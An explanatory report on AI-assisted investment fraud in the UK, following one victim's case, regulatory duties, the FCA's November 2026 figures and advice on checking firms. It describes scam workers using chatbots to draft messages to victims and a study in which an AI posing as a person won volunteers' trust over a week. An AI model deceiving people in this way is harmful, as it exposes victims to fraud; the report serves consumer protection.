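# How the UK protects consumers from AI investment fraud: firm checks, advertising rules and refunds after the FCA's November 2026 warning

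## How an AI-made investment scam works, and who is responsible at each step

Investment fraud means taking people's money for an investment that does not exist, or that the seller never intends to buy for them. In 2025, 34,673 people in the UK reported it and criminals took £879.8 million, an average of £25,612 per victim, according to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Most of the method is older than generative AI. Scammers use a trusted name to attract attention, then a patient salesman persuades the victim to hand over money. AI has made the fake material they use cheaper to produce. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, told people to check a firm before investing (FCA, 2026). Reports of scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year, according to Investment Week's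 *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026).

An AI-generated promotion is an advert, post, video, voice recording or message that offers an investment and was made or altered with AI. It can be as simple as an AI-written chat message from an invented adviser, and it need not contain a deepfake. A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A financial promotion is the legal term for an invitation or inducement to invest, and UK law restricts who may make one. An authorised firm has permission from the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority to carry on specified financial activities in the UK.

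*Investment scams surge*, Lipson's August 2026 investigation for the consumer organisation Which?, describes what happened to a retired woman from Yorkshire, whom Lipson calls Kate. Kate was lucky to lose only £200, but she went through most of the usual stages of an investment scam.

### The video

Kate saw a fake clip of the television debate programme *Question Time* on Instagram. In it, the politician Nigel Farage accused Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, of not telling the public that they could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off, the audience cheered, and Farage gave out a phone number. The real Farage had not been on the programme for more than a year, but Kate thought the clip was real and rang the number.

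AI's role is most obvious at this step. Fraudsters have long put celebrities' photographs beside invented quotations, but AI now lets them fake a video of Farage talking in a familiar studio. In its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom cites one safety technology firm's estimate that the cost of cloning a voice fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. Fraudsters can also take a real company's advert and use AI to slightly change the words or pictures.

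When Ofcom showed people a fake advert on a social media service, featuring a public figure who has repeatedly said they do not do adverts, 23% thought it was genuine and another 18% were unsure. These figures do not separate the effect of AI from the older tactic of using a trusted person's image, so they are better evidence that such adverts fool people than that AI is the reason.

Even with AI, criminals still have to get a deepfake in front of people, by buying advertising space, running their own accounts or hijacking other people's. Ofcom quotes a study in which the security company Gen Digital examined 14.5 million adverts on Meta's services in the EU and UK over 23 days and traced 56% of the scam adverts to the same ten advertisers. The scam adverts included fake shops and malware, so the share for investment scams alone could be quite different. If it is nearly as high, a few advertisers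 place many of the investment scam adverts, and blocking them would matter more than spotting each new video. But banned advertisers open new accounts or move to spare ones, and scripts can fill in large numbers of fake profiles.

### Advert, post or message

Which rules apply to a video like Kate's depends on how it reached her.

The video was a paid-for advert if the platform was paid to show it under a contract that settled where it would appear. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to keep fraudulent paid-for adverts away from users and to take them down quickly. The Act calls these platforms categorised services. They are the biggest services where users share content with each other (Category 1) and the biggest search engines (Category 2A). Ofcom enforces these duties, but its codes on how to meet them are still drafts.

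Those advertising duties do not apply if somebody simply posted the video, even as an influencer's sales pitch. The Act's general duties on illegal content apply instead, and Ofcom's codes for those duties are already in force.

The Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties can apply to messages inside a chat app, which count as user content much as posts do. But the Act's definition of regulated user content excludes emails, text messages and live one-to-one voice calls. A scam that begins as an advert and continues by phone therefore moves outside the rules that Ofcom enforces against platforms, usually within a day or so of the first click.

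The restriction on financial promotions, by contrast, applies to what someone says, whatever channel they use. An unauthorised stranger who pitches an investment by phone can break it just as an advertiser can. The FCA enforces the restriction, but such callers are hard to find.

Ordinary users can hardly be expected to tell a paid-for advert from an ordinary post, because they cannot see payments or contracts on a phone screen. Ofcom explained to people what a paid-for advert was and then tested them on six examples. Before the test, 80% felt confident, but only 3% got all six right and 52% got three or fewer. It is unclear from Lipson's account of Kate's case whether the Farage clip was an advert or an ordinary post, and Instagram's duties would differ between the two.

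### The website and the adviser

The advert carries a link more often than a phone number. The link leads to a landing page, which repeats the offer and asks for a name, an email address and a phone number. Some fraudsters use cloaking, which shows the platform's checking system a harmless page at that address while the victim sees the scam. The law treats the page one click behind an advert as part of the advert on search engines but not on social media, although a social media platform may consider that page when it judges the advert.

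The fraudsters then get in touch. Among people who had interacted with a suspect advert, 24% told Ofcom that a scammer contacted them afterwards, most often by email, followed by phone. Others end up in a chat group or talking to an "adviser" on a messaging app. Kate called and reached a man who claimed to be in Amsterdam. He asked if she had any investing experience, and when she said no, he told her that someone would ring back. The man who rang back called himself Daniel Neveraski, from Munich, and he represented a trading website named KnightPips.

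People inside the industry describe a similar handover. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which the scammer builds a friendship or love affair over weeks before mentioning an investment, so they are only partly comparable to a fake trading firm. Junior workers find out a target's job, habits and investment experience, drop unpromising targets and chat with the rest. Senior staff take over when it is time to extract money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the chatting.

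Most of the labour goes into conversation, which is also where AI could cut costs most. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a reply, or had their own drafts translated and polished. They used face-swapping software to get through short "verification" video calls. Having one worker run many AI-drafted conversations at once was still at the pilot stage because, insiders said, forced labour cost less than paying for the models. Gressel and colleagues expect that to reverse as model prices fall.

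They also tested whether a model could do the job alone. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, a person and an AI system posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46% of the time and the human 18%, a difference of only about six volunteers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, and nobody asked for money. The result is decent evidence that a model can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but weak evidence about whether it could persuade someone to hand over their pension. However, the system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

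Convincing scam websites were already cheap before AI. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading site, including source code and a mobile version, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping platform. AI can produce the supporting material around such a site. The Quantum AI scheme, for example, used fabricated news articles and synthetic testimonials alongside its deepfakes.

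A clone firm is a variant of this scam that uses the name, reference number or other details of a real authorised firm. Lipson heard from another victim who started with a similar Farage deepfake on YouTube and ended up dealing with a clone.

At this stage the official defences are mostly warnings and takedowns. The FCA publishes warnings about unauthorised firms and runs a public lookup tool, Firm Checker. The National Cyber Security Centre helps remove scam websites. Warnings and takedowns tend to come after a site has started taking money. KnightPips, for example, had registered its web address the previous December. The FCA issued its warning when Which? was already investigating, and the site went offline shortly after Lipson contacted the company.

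### The payments

Daniel first persuaded Kate to put £200 into currency trading, which she paid by credit card. These scams normally start with a small payment, which gets the victim used to paying and lets the site show the money growing. The FCA's consumer guide *Crypto investment scams* (2018, since updated) explains that fraudsters may manipulate software to fake prices and returns. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, victims could often withdraw a little real money early on, which is more persuasive than gains shown on the site.

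The next day Daniel told Kate that the Iran war was pushing oil prices up sharply and that she should buy oil. She asked why the FCA had no record of KnightPips. He answered that the firm could not register because it traded in US dollars, which is false but hard for a beginner to recognise as false. He also warned her that her bank would probably tell her not to go ahead, so that any objection from the bank would seem to confirm what he had said.

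Kate then tried to send a total of £17,000. Daniel said the money had not arrived. By then she had doubts and rang her bank, which stopped the payments.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is deceived into sending the bank payment themselves. Even with a convincing deepfake, the criminals need an account they can empty and someone to persuade the victim to send the money. Nothing in Kate's story after the video needed AI, and insiders in every compound that Gressel and colleagues covered said that skilled humans still did the persuading.

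Ofcom reports evidence that criminals use AI to fabricate identity documents and get past the checks that financial institutions make on new customers. If this works at scale, it makes accounts for collecting stolen money easier to open. Kate had also sent KnightPips her driving licence, proof of address and a video selfie, supposedly for identity checks, which gave the scammers nearly everything they would need to impersonate her.

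At this step, responsibility passes to the banks, which can question or delay a suspicious payment and must refund most consumer victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the networks that carry bank transfers, set the refund rule.

The government plans to abolish the PSR and give its work to the FCA. It consulted on this in September 2025 and set out its response in *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026). The Bill that would make the change started in the House of Lords in the 2026-27 session, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Some PSR staff have already transferred and do PSR work from inside FCA teams, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). However, the PSR keeps its statutory powers until Parliament passes the legislation,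 according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (26 November 2026).

### The blocked withdrawal and the second scam

Victims who get further into the scam than Kate usually discover the fraud when they try to withdraw money. The scammers demand a fee or tax first, freeze the account or claim there is a system error, and use each obstacle to ask for a little more money. Some people find out months later. Reports to Report Fraud peaked in July and September 2025, when many people review their investments. Kate asked for her £200 back, and a caller eventually told her that a "poor investment" had used up all of it. Other callers kept ringing to persuade her to put in more.

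Next, someone claiming to be a police officer, a lawyer or a recovery specialist says they have traced the victim's money and can return it for an upfront fee. The FCA calls these recovery room scams and warns that fraudsters may sell a victim's details to other criminals. This stage needs AI least, because the scammers work from a list of people who have already paid once. Posing as an official can be enough to get money. In 2024 the FCA received 10,379 reports of scammers pretending to be the FCA, and 991 people handed over money.

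A victim in England, Wales or Northern Ireland should report the crime to Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. A victim in Scotland should report it to Police Scotland. Of people who realised they had been scammed through an online advert, only 8% told Ofcom that they had reported it to Report Fraud, while 20% said they had told the platform, their bank or both.

Victims must claim a refund from their bank, as reporting the crime does not start a claim. If the bank refuses, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which investigates consumers' complaints against financial firms outside the courts, as Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation* explains. The complaint has to be about the bank's conduct. The Ombudsman cannot consider complaints about an unauthorised firm like KnightPips, and the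 FCA warns that people who invest in crypto generally cannot use the service either.

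## What the FCA's November 2026 figures show

The FCA's warning of 26 November 2026 included a count of fraud reports and a survey of the public. Reports of investment fraud that mentioned suspected use of AI rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the year to March 2026, according to the announcement as reprinted in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. This is an increase of 395%.

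The FCA also said that investment fraud victims lost an average of £28,188 in 2025/26. That average includes cases that didn't involve AI, but it is easy to misread as a figure for AI scams, and Investment Week ran it directly under a headline about them. Reports that mention AI involve much less money. City of London Police, which runs Report Fraud, put the losses in them at £9.6 million, or about £10,000 per report.

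### Are all 956 reports about investments?

The FCA's two figures probably include other kinds of fraud as well as investment fraud. City of London Police published the same numbers with its first annual assessment of Report Fraud's data, but described them as all the reports in which a victim identified AI as a factor. Investment fraud was the largest group among them, so there must have been others. Some victims, for example, believed that criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking security.

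The two descriptions can't both be right. The police version is more likely, since the police collect the reports and the low average loss fits it. If so, there were fewer than 956 reports of AI-related investment fraud in 2025/26, and the 395% rise covers AI-related fraud of every kind. Reports of AI investment fraud alone may have risen faster or more slowly.

Either way, the 956 AI reports are few compared with all investment fraud reports. Action Fraud received 25,843 investment fraud reports in 2024, according to City of London Police, and the 2025 total was 34,673. Even if every AI report was about an investment, AI came up in about 0.7% of investment fraud reports in the earlier year and 2.8% in the later one. These shares are rough because the totals are for calendar years, each of which overlaps with the FCA's year by only nine months.

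### Why the count rose

Investment fraud reports of all kinds rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. If mentions of AI had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 260 of them in 2025/26. The overall rise doesn't explain the other 700 or so. Criminals may have used AI more, victims may have become quicker to suspect it, or the reporting system may have become better at recording their suspicions.

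The reporting system changed on 4 December 2025, about two-thirds of the way through the FCA's later year, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud. The disruption led the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the official crime figures, to leave recorded fraud out of its July 2026 bulletin, *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), while the police aligned the old data with the new. When the figures returned in October, they showed that the public had made 348,944 fraud reports directly to Report Fraud in the year to June 2026, 15% more than the year before. The ONS attributed some of that increase to improvements in the system. It also warned that the redesign had changed how the police record offences, so year-to-year changes may partly reflect the new system.

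A 15% rise in the total number of reports collected can't by itself explain a fivefold rise in AI-related reports. A new form could, if it asked victims directly about AI and the old one relied on them to mention it. When the police announced the figures, they did not explain what makes a report count as AI-related.

If the new form caused the whole increase, victims would have kept mentioning AI at the 2024/25 rate until the changeover. Action Fraud would have taken about 130 such reports by then, and Report Fraud would have taken the other 825 or so in under four months, about 13 times the old daily rate. That is a large increase for a form to cause, although adding a tick-box to a questionnaire can have surprisingly large effects. Monthly counts would make the cause much clearer. A sudden jump in December 2025 would suggest the form, and a steady climb through the year would suggest the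 scams or public awareness.

Greater awareness of AI scams almost certainly explains some of the rise. City of London Police describe a victim who invested after seeing a social media video in which a celebrity seemed to recommend an investment. A trading platform showed the victim apparent profits, and the scammers encouraged further payments. The victim later came across warnings suggesting that the video was AI-generated and linked to a scam. Without those warnings, the victim's report might never have mentioned AI. More publicity about deepfakes therefore raises the number of reports mentioning AI even if criminals change nothing, and the FCA's own announcement may well raise the 2026/27 figure.

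### What "suspected" AI leaves out

The count depends on what victims suspect, and they can be wrong in both directions.

Some people will blame AI for material that criminals made without it. A real interview with new subtitles, a lookalike or competent conventional video editing can look like a deepfake to someone who has just learned that the investment was fake.

Victims probably miss far more AI use than they report, because much of it happens out of their sight. A victim who receives a fluent, friendly message has no particular reason to wonder whether a scam-compound worker got it from ChatGPT. Victims also don't see the AI-made identity documents that help criminals open bank accounts. Those who still believe that the celebrity in the video was real won't mention AI.

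Some people never report the fraud. About 700,000 UK adults experienced an investment-related fraud or scam in the 12 months to May 2024, according to FCA data in RegTech Analyst's *FCA launches Firm Checker after 700,000 scam victims*. That is about 27 people for every report Action Fraud received in 2024. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and some of the 700,000 may have lost nothing. But the estimate probably comes from the FCA's Financial Lives survey, which uses a random sample of addresses, so it doesn't depend on who contacts the police.

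According to Report Fraud, people over 60 are the most likely to report investment fraud, partly because they have more savings to lose. The count therefore probably underrepresents younger adults, who are the most likely to say they have seen AI-generated promotions.

The figure of 956 is almost certainly far too low as a measure of how many scams use AI. The 395% increase is harder to judge, because awareness and the new system could both have inflated it. The National Assessment Centre, whose 2025 fraud assessment informed the government's 2026 Fraud Strategy, drew on its own intelligence as well as public sources and found that criminals were increasingly using generative AI. This is some evidence of a real increase that doesn't rely on victims noticing anything, but it doesn't confirm the size of the FCA's figure.

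### How much money people lost

The switch to Report Fraud did not affect banks' separate record of losses. UK Finance, the trade association for banks and payment firms, recorded £221.5 million in investment fraud losses in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, according to Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026). Report Fraud's total for that year was almost four times as high.

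| Measure | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports mentioning AI | 193 (2024/25) | 956 (2025/26) | +395% |
| Losses in those reports | £1.2m (2024/25) | £9.6m (2025/26) | +700% |
| All investment fraud reports to the police service | 25,843 (2024) | 34,673 (2025) | +34% |
| Losses in those reports | £649.1m (2024) | £879.8m (2025) | +36% |
| Investment fraud losses recorded by UK Finance | about £158m (2024) | £221.5m (2025) | +40% |

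(Report Fraud itself gives the rise in investment fraud reports as 31%, perhaps because the police revised the 2024 count after first publishing it. UK Finance's 2024 figure in the table is worked back from the 40% increase.)

The two totals differ so much mainly because they count different things. UK Finance's £221.5 million is part of its total for APP fraud, so it covers bank payments that customers made themselves and their banks recorded as fraud. Report Fraud records what victims say they lost, however they paid. Kate's credit card payment, for example, could count towards Report Fraud's total but not UK Finance's APP fraud figure.

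Cryptocurrency probably widens the gap. It was the supposed investment in 66% of the reports to Action Fraud in 2024. Many victims of crypto scams first move money to an account in their own name at an exchange, then send the crypto to the criminal, so the bank may see only a customer paying themselves. Some victims may also report the balance shown on the scam website, including profits that never existed, which would inflate the police figure.

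The two series' growth rates are much closer than their totals. Losses rose by 36% in one and 40% in the other, even though different organisations collected the data in different ways. Investment fraud losses therefore probably rose by more than a third in 2025.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Losses in the reports that mention AI rose by only £8.4 million, while losses in all investment fraud reports rose by about £231 million. Even allowing for the mismatched years, the reports that mention AI account for less than 4% of the increase. Tennant writes in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* that criminals' use of AI is driving much of the growth in fraud. That could be true if criminals also use AI in ways that victims don't notice or mention, but these figures can't show whether they do.

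Total APP fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Within that, losses to purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, rose by 20%, and losses to romance fraud by 22%, according to MoneyWeek. Investment fraud losses grew about twice as fast. AI might explain the difference, but so might the unstable markets and economic uncertainty that the police also say fraudsters are exploiting.

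The average investment fraud loss of £28,188 is about 12 times the average APP case in 2025, which cost a little over £2,300, according to Which?. The ONS found in its household crime survey that 70% of the fraud incidents that cost victims money in the year to March 2025 cost them less than £250, and only 1% cost £10,000 or more. But the £28,188 figure is a mean, which a few people losing a whole pension can raise a lot, so a typical investment fraud victim probably loses less.

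The household survey covers crimes that people never reported, but its main figures are little help in checking the FCA's trend. They group investment fraud with charity fraud under "other fraud" and don't show whether AI was involved. The survey estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, up 11%, but the increase came from bank and credit account fraud, such as criminals using stolen card details.

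### What people think they can spot

The FCA also reported that a third of UK adults (33%), equivalent to roughly 18 million people, said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Among those who thought they had seen a fake promotion featuring a well-known person, Martin Lewis, the consumer finance journalist, was named most often.

Like the fraud reports, these answers measure what people believed. Some people will have seen AI-generated promotions without realising, and others will have mistaken ordinary adverts for AI-generated ones. Some of the promotions may also have been lawful, since authorised firms can use AI to make their adverts.

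| | Adults overall | Under-35s | Over-65s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they saw an AI-generated investment promotion in the past year | 33% | 56% | – |
| Think they could identify an investment scam that used AI | 62% | 74% | – |
| Think they could tell if a recording of a well-known person was AI-made or altered | 49% | – | – |
| Would check that a firm is FCA-authorised before investing | – | 38% | 73% |

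The results reprinted by Actuarial Post don't include a sample size or fieldwork dates, so small differences between groups would not mean much. But the 35-percentage-point gap between younger and older people on checking a firm is too large to be due to chance in any survey of reasonable size.

More people think they could identify an AI scam (62%) than a faked recording (49%). These answers are compatible because you can recognise a scam without knowing whether the video is real. An offer to turn £200 into a fortune is suspicious whoever appears to be making it. The 49% is the figure to compare with experiments on deepfakes.

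### How well people recognise deepfakes

People are not very good at spotting deepfakes, and often do little better than guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling the results of 56 papers. In such studies, researchers typically show people a mixture of real and fake material and ask which is which. Average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. People did best with audio, at 62%, followed by video at 57% and images at 53%, but the uncertainty range for each of these averages included 50%. Most of the fakes came from systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so people would probably find today's fakes harder to detect.

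Newer experiments are no more encouraging. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people recordings of real voices and AI copies of them. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure matters more for a scam that imitates a celebrity's voice, because the scam relies on listeners believing they are hearing that person, such as Martin Lewis.

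Training makes people somewhat better at spotting AI-generated faces. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, asked people to judge whether faces were real or computer-generated. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition ability caught only 31% of the fake faces. Those who had spent about five minutes learning to look for common flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, caught 51%. Even people with exceptional face-recognition skills caught only 64% after training. Developers of image generators are trying to remove these flaws, so the training may become less useful.

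Participants in an experiment know that some of what they see is fake and are looking for it, so they are probably more likely to spot a fake than someone scrolling through Instagram. But a real promotion also has clues that a bare face or voice lacks, such as absurd returns or a public figure who is known never to do adverts. Ofcom's fake advert had a clue of that kind, and many people still did not recognise it as fake.

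The more fake videos people see, the more likely they are to be fooled by at least one. Someone who correctly judges 57% of fake videos, and whose mistakes are independent, has only about a 6% chance of catching five in a row. Real mistakes are not independent, since a person who has learned that Martin Lewis never advertises investments will reject every advert that shows him doing so, without needing to judge whether the video is fake.

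### Why the FCA tells people to check the firm

"Learn to spot it" is therefore poor advice if it means learning to spot AI. People are bad at this, and it will probably get harder. Spotting AI also doesn't show whether an offer is a scam. Someone who judged adverts this way and never missed a deepfake would still fall for a scam whose advert used a human actor, and would turn down an authorised firm that had made its advert with AI.

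Learning to recognise a suspicious offer is more useful. According to RegTech Analyst, 72% of UK adults say they always or usually reject unsolicited contact about pensions or investments, a rule they can follow without forming any view about AI. The rule helps less when people come across a video on their own phones, as Kate did, because nobody seems to have contacted them.

The FCA advises people to use Firm Checker to see whether a firm is authorised for the service it offers, and then to contact the firm using the details given there. The check does not depend on how convincing a video is, so better deepfakes do not make it less reliable. It also works the same way whether the offer arrived as an advert, a post or a phone call.

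The survey gives two reasons for caution about how well this advice will work. Under-35s are the group most likely to believe they have seen AI-generated promotions, yet only 38% of them say they would check. Although 73% of over-65s say they would check, people over 60 are the most likely to report investment fraud. Older people have more money to lose, which partly explains this, but some of them presumably meant to check and didn't, or were persuaded to ignore what they found, as Kate was.

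## Checking a firm before investing

Kate found that the FCA had no record of KnightPips but still tried to send it £17,000. Checking a firm protects people only if they understand the result and don't let anyone persuade them to ignore it.

The FCA launched Firm Checker in December 2025. An early version was already live for a small number of users, according to Baxter's *Regulator soft launches £2.5m firm checker tool to help protect consumers*. This probably explains why the FCA counts the tool's use from January 2025. The FCA already had a public register, but it contained far more information than most people needed and was written in regulatory language.

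The FCA presented the tool as a way to fight investment and pension scams, which it estimated had affected around 800,000 people in the year to May 2024. Among people who had experienced one of these scams or an APP fraud, 17% first came across it on social media, 17% through a phone call and 16% through a text or messaging app.

### Firm Checker, the Register and the Warning List

The Financial Services Register is the full public record of firms and individuals the FCA has authorised or registered. Firm Checker uses the same data but shows only what a consumer is likely to need. The Warning List names firms and individuals the FCA believes are operating without permission. It had 19,101 entries in 2026, according to the FCA's Warning List page (2016, since updated).

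| | Firm Checker | Financial Services Register | Warning List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which services a firm may offer | Yes, in plain language | Yes, in regulatory detail | No |
| Covers individuals | No | Yes | Yes, if they seem to be working without permission |
| Shows past fines and restrictions on crypto business | No | Yes | No |
| Firms that have lost their authorisation | Left out | Marked "No longer authorised" or "Revoked" | Not covered as such |
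| What it means if a firm is missing | A warning sign | A warning sign | Very little |

The last row matters most. A scammer can invent a new name in minutes, so a name that isn't on the Warning List may just be new. Firms have to apply to the FCA to get on the Register, so a firm that is missing from it has probably never had permission, or has lost it. A firm may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a spelling mistake or a product that the FCA doesn't regulate, but someone who invests anyway still gives up most of the usual protection.

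Most people don't need to open the Warning List, because searches on Firm Checker and the Register also show the FCA's published warnings.

The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023, since updated) distinguishes between "registered" and "authorised" firms. A registered firm meets certain requirements but can't offer services that need authorisation. Its customers are unlikely to have access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which can compensate customers when an authorised firm goes out of business. A firm that truthfully describes itself as "FCA registered" may therefore offer much less protection than a customer expects.

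### How to do the check

1. Type the FCA's web address yourself to reach Firm Checker. The FCA's *Protect yourself from scams* (2017, since updated) warns people never to follow a link to it from an email or a company's website.
2. Search for the firm's name. You can also search by website, postcode, company number or firm reference number (FRN), the number that the FCA gives each firm.
3. Tick the product or service that the firm is offering you. As Radmore describes in *FCA launches "Firm Checker"* (2025), the tool then shows whether the firm has permission for that service and lists the other services it may provide.
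4. Compare the FRN, phone number and website with the ones you already have. Then end the conversation and contact the firm using the details on Firm Checker.

The second and third steps check whether a firm exists and is allowed to sell the investment. Only the fourth checks whether the person on the phone works for that firm. It is the easiest step to skip, because by then the user has seen that the firm is authorised.

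The contact details may be missing or out of date. Firms supply their own, and most must update or confirm them at least once a year. If there are no details, or the firm claims that they are out of date, the FCA advises calling its helpline on 0800 111 6768. A fraudster posing as a real firm has an obvious reason to claim that the listed number is old, so checking with the helpline is better than trusting the caller.

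### What four searches would show

An unauthorised firm is easiest to identify if it is already on the Warning List. For example, a search for ALLTRADERS PIPS brings up an FCA notice that tells people to avoid dealing with the firm and lists four addresses for it, two in England and two in the United States. Even someone in a hurry would probably realise they should avoid the firm. But the notice says only that the firm "may be" providing services without permission, and a persuasive salesman could present that as a misunderstanding. Fraudsters also often change names, so a search for the new name may not find the warning about the old one.

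A search of the Warning List finds nothing if an unauthorised firm is too new to be listed, as KnightPips once was. The right response is to stop, or at least to ring the FCA, but a hurried user might conclude that nobody has complained about the firm. That mistake is easier to make on the Warning List than on Firm Checker, because people search the list for bad news and feel relieved when they find none.

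One investor checked the FCA's Warning List, found no notice about a crypto firm and seems to have concluded that the firm was safe. The investor complained about the FCA, asking for £15,000 and alleging, among other things, that it had removed an earlier notice. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about the FCA, agreed with the FCA that the complaints scheme excluded this complaint, so the investor received nothing through the scheme.

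A clone firm is more dangerous because the search appears to go well. The fraudster quotes the name and FRN of a real authorised firm, and the user enters them into Firm Checker, which correctly shows that the real firm is authorised and has permission for the service. A hurried user would conclude that the offer is genuine and trust it more than before the check. The user can detect the fraud from the phone number and website, which are not the real firm's.

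Sometimes the FCA already knows about the clone and has published a separate warning. Its entry for Experia Markets is labelled "clone of FCA authorised firm" and gives the addresses that the fraudsters use. Its warning about Knight Cover includes the real firm's correct details and says that the fraudsters may change theirs over time. But the user has to notice the right entry. In its article *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to fight scams*, Which? reports that a search for HSBC returned 16 firms, five of them marked as unauthorised. Someone talking to a fake HSBC adviser could easily open one of the other 11 without checking the rest.

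Of the 584 alerts the FCA issued in the last quarter of 2024, 11% (about 64) involved clone firms, according to its *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4*. Clones' share of victims could be higher or lower, since one clone may take money from many people.

In the fourth case, the firm is real and the contact details match, but it doesn't have permission for the product it is offering. Firm Checker shows this only after the user ticks the product, so someone who stops once they see that the firm is authorised will miss it. The FCA says to avoid a firm that lacks the right permission, even if it is authorised for something else, because the customer would have no access to the Ombudsman or the FSCS.

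Authorised firms may also sell products that the FCA doesn't regulate, and Firm Checker doesn't show those products. It also leaves out restrictions on a firm's crypto business and whether the firm can hold clients' money. Anyone considering crypto or about to hand over a large sum should check the full Register as well.

### How fraudsters get around the check

Checking a firm against the FCA's database works because a fraudster doesn't control the information in it. A fraudster can use AI to make a perfect deepfake of Martin Lewis and to write the website, the brochure and the glowing reviews. None of this adds an entry to the database or changes the phone number on a real firm's record.

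Fraudsters therefore do better to mislead the person doing the check, as Daniel did with his excuse about US dollars. He had also kept assuring Kate that KnightPips was regulated, which is hard to reconcile with the excuse, but a beginner in the middle of a phone call is unlikely to notice. The check correctly found no record of the firm, and Kate understood that this was odd, but she then asked Daniel about it, who had the strongest reason to explain it away.

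It would have been safer to ask the FCA's helpline. A simpler rule is not to invest if the firm's record is missing, whatever the explanation, because someone who has decided this in advance doesn't need to out-argue a scammer about currency regulation. Lipson advises people to hang up while they check, since a genuine caller shouldn't mind waiting.

The check also fails if the user looks up one firm and deals with another. In the clone case, people confirm that a firm is authorised and then go back to the original caller. A scammer can also send the victim to a genuine firm first. The victim might open an account there, after the firm passes every step of the check, and then move the money to a fake trading site. Checking that site too would expose the problem, but the victim may feel that the checking is already done.

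Fraudsters may also copy the FCA's website and alter a warning page to make a scam firm look authorised, according to the FCA's guide to fake FCA communications (2021, since updated). In *Fake Financial Services Register link*, the FCA reported an attempt to reproduce the whole Register on another site.

The addresses of these copies can be very close to the real ones. The genuine Register's address has a dot between "register" and "fca". One fake in the FCA's *Alert for firms* differs only in having a hyphen there, so a user who checks only that the address ends in the right letters would accept it. How people reach the Register therefore matters a great deal, because a fraudster who supplies the link controls the result, and the victim may think they have checked the firm independently.

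Scammers can also make the FCA's helpline number appear on a victim's screen, so an incoming call from that number doesn't prove that the FCA is calling. Ringing the number yourself is much safer. The FCA doesn't list its own employees on the Register, so you can't use it to check whether a caller works there. The FCA says that its staff won't share photo ID to prove who they are and that it doesn't use WhatsApp.

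In the first half of 2025, 4,465 people told the FCA about scams that used its name, and 480 of them (about one in nine) had sent money. Almost two-thirds of the reports came from people aged 56 or over. Most of the methods the FCA described, such as false promises to recover stolen crypto, had nothing to do with checking a firm. The figures show that the FCA's name helps fraudsters get money, but they don't measure how many people have relied on a fake Register.

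The genuine Register is occasionally wrong. In 2016, an investor checked it before buying bonds from a company that claimed to be a credit union, and it listed the credit union as authorised. The real credit union had dissolved in 2012. The FCA knew this but had prioritised other updates, according to MoneyAge's *FCA to pay investor £22k for 'woefully inaccurate' register*, and the complaints commissioner told it to pay the investor £22,000. The FCA now says Firm Checker updates take 24 hours on average, but it doesn't guarantee the information that firms supply. Errors like this are probably rare compared with misreadings of correct entries.

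### How long the Warning List takes

KnightPips could have operated for up to eight months before the FCA's warning, judging by the dates of its web registration and Lipson's article. The gap may be much shorter, because Lipson doesn't date the warning and a fraudster can register a web address months before using it. Judging the FCA's speed would also require knowing when somebody first told it about KnightPips.

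KnightPips showed public signs of trouble. It claimed to have Apple and Android apps, but Which? found nothing under its name in the main app stores. When Which? checked Trustpilot, 80% of the firm's reviews gave it one star. KnightPips had routinely flagged bad reviews to Trustpilot, which removed many of them, so customers had probably complained more than the page showed.

A journalist's interest may have prompted the KnightPips warning, or the FCA may have been preparing it anyway. In an earlier case that reached the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2022), a complainant who said they had reported over 900 scams to the FCA alleged that it had issued a warning in December 2020 only because a journalist had asked its press office why there wasn't one. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because delays are most likely to become public when a journalist is already involved.

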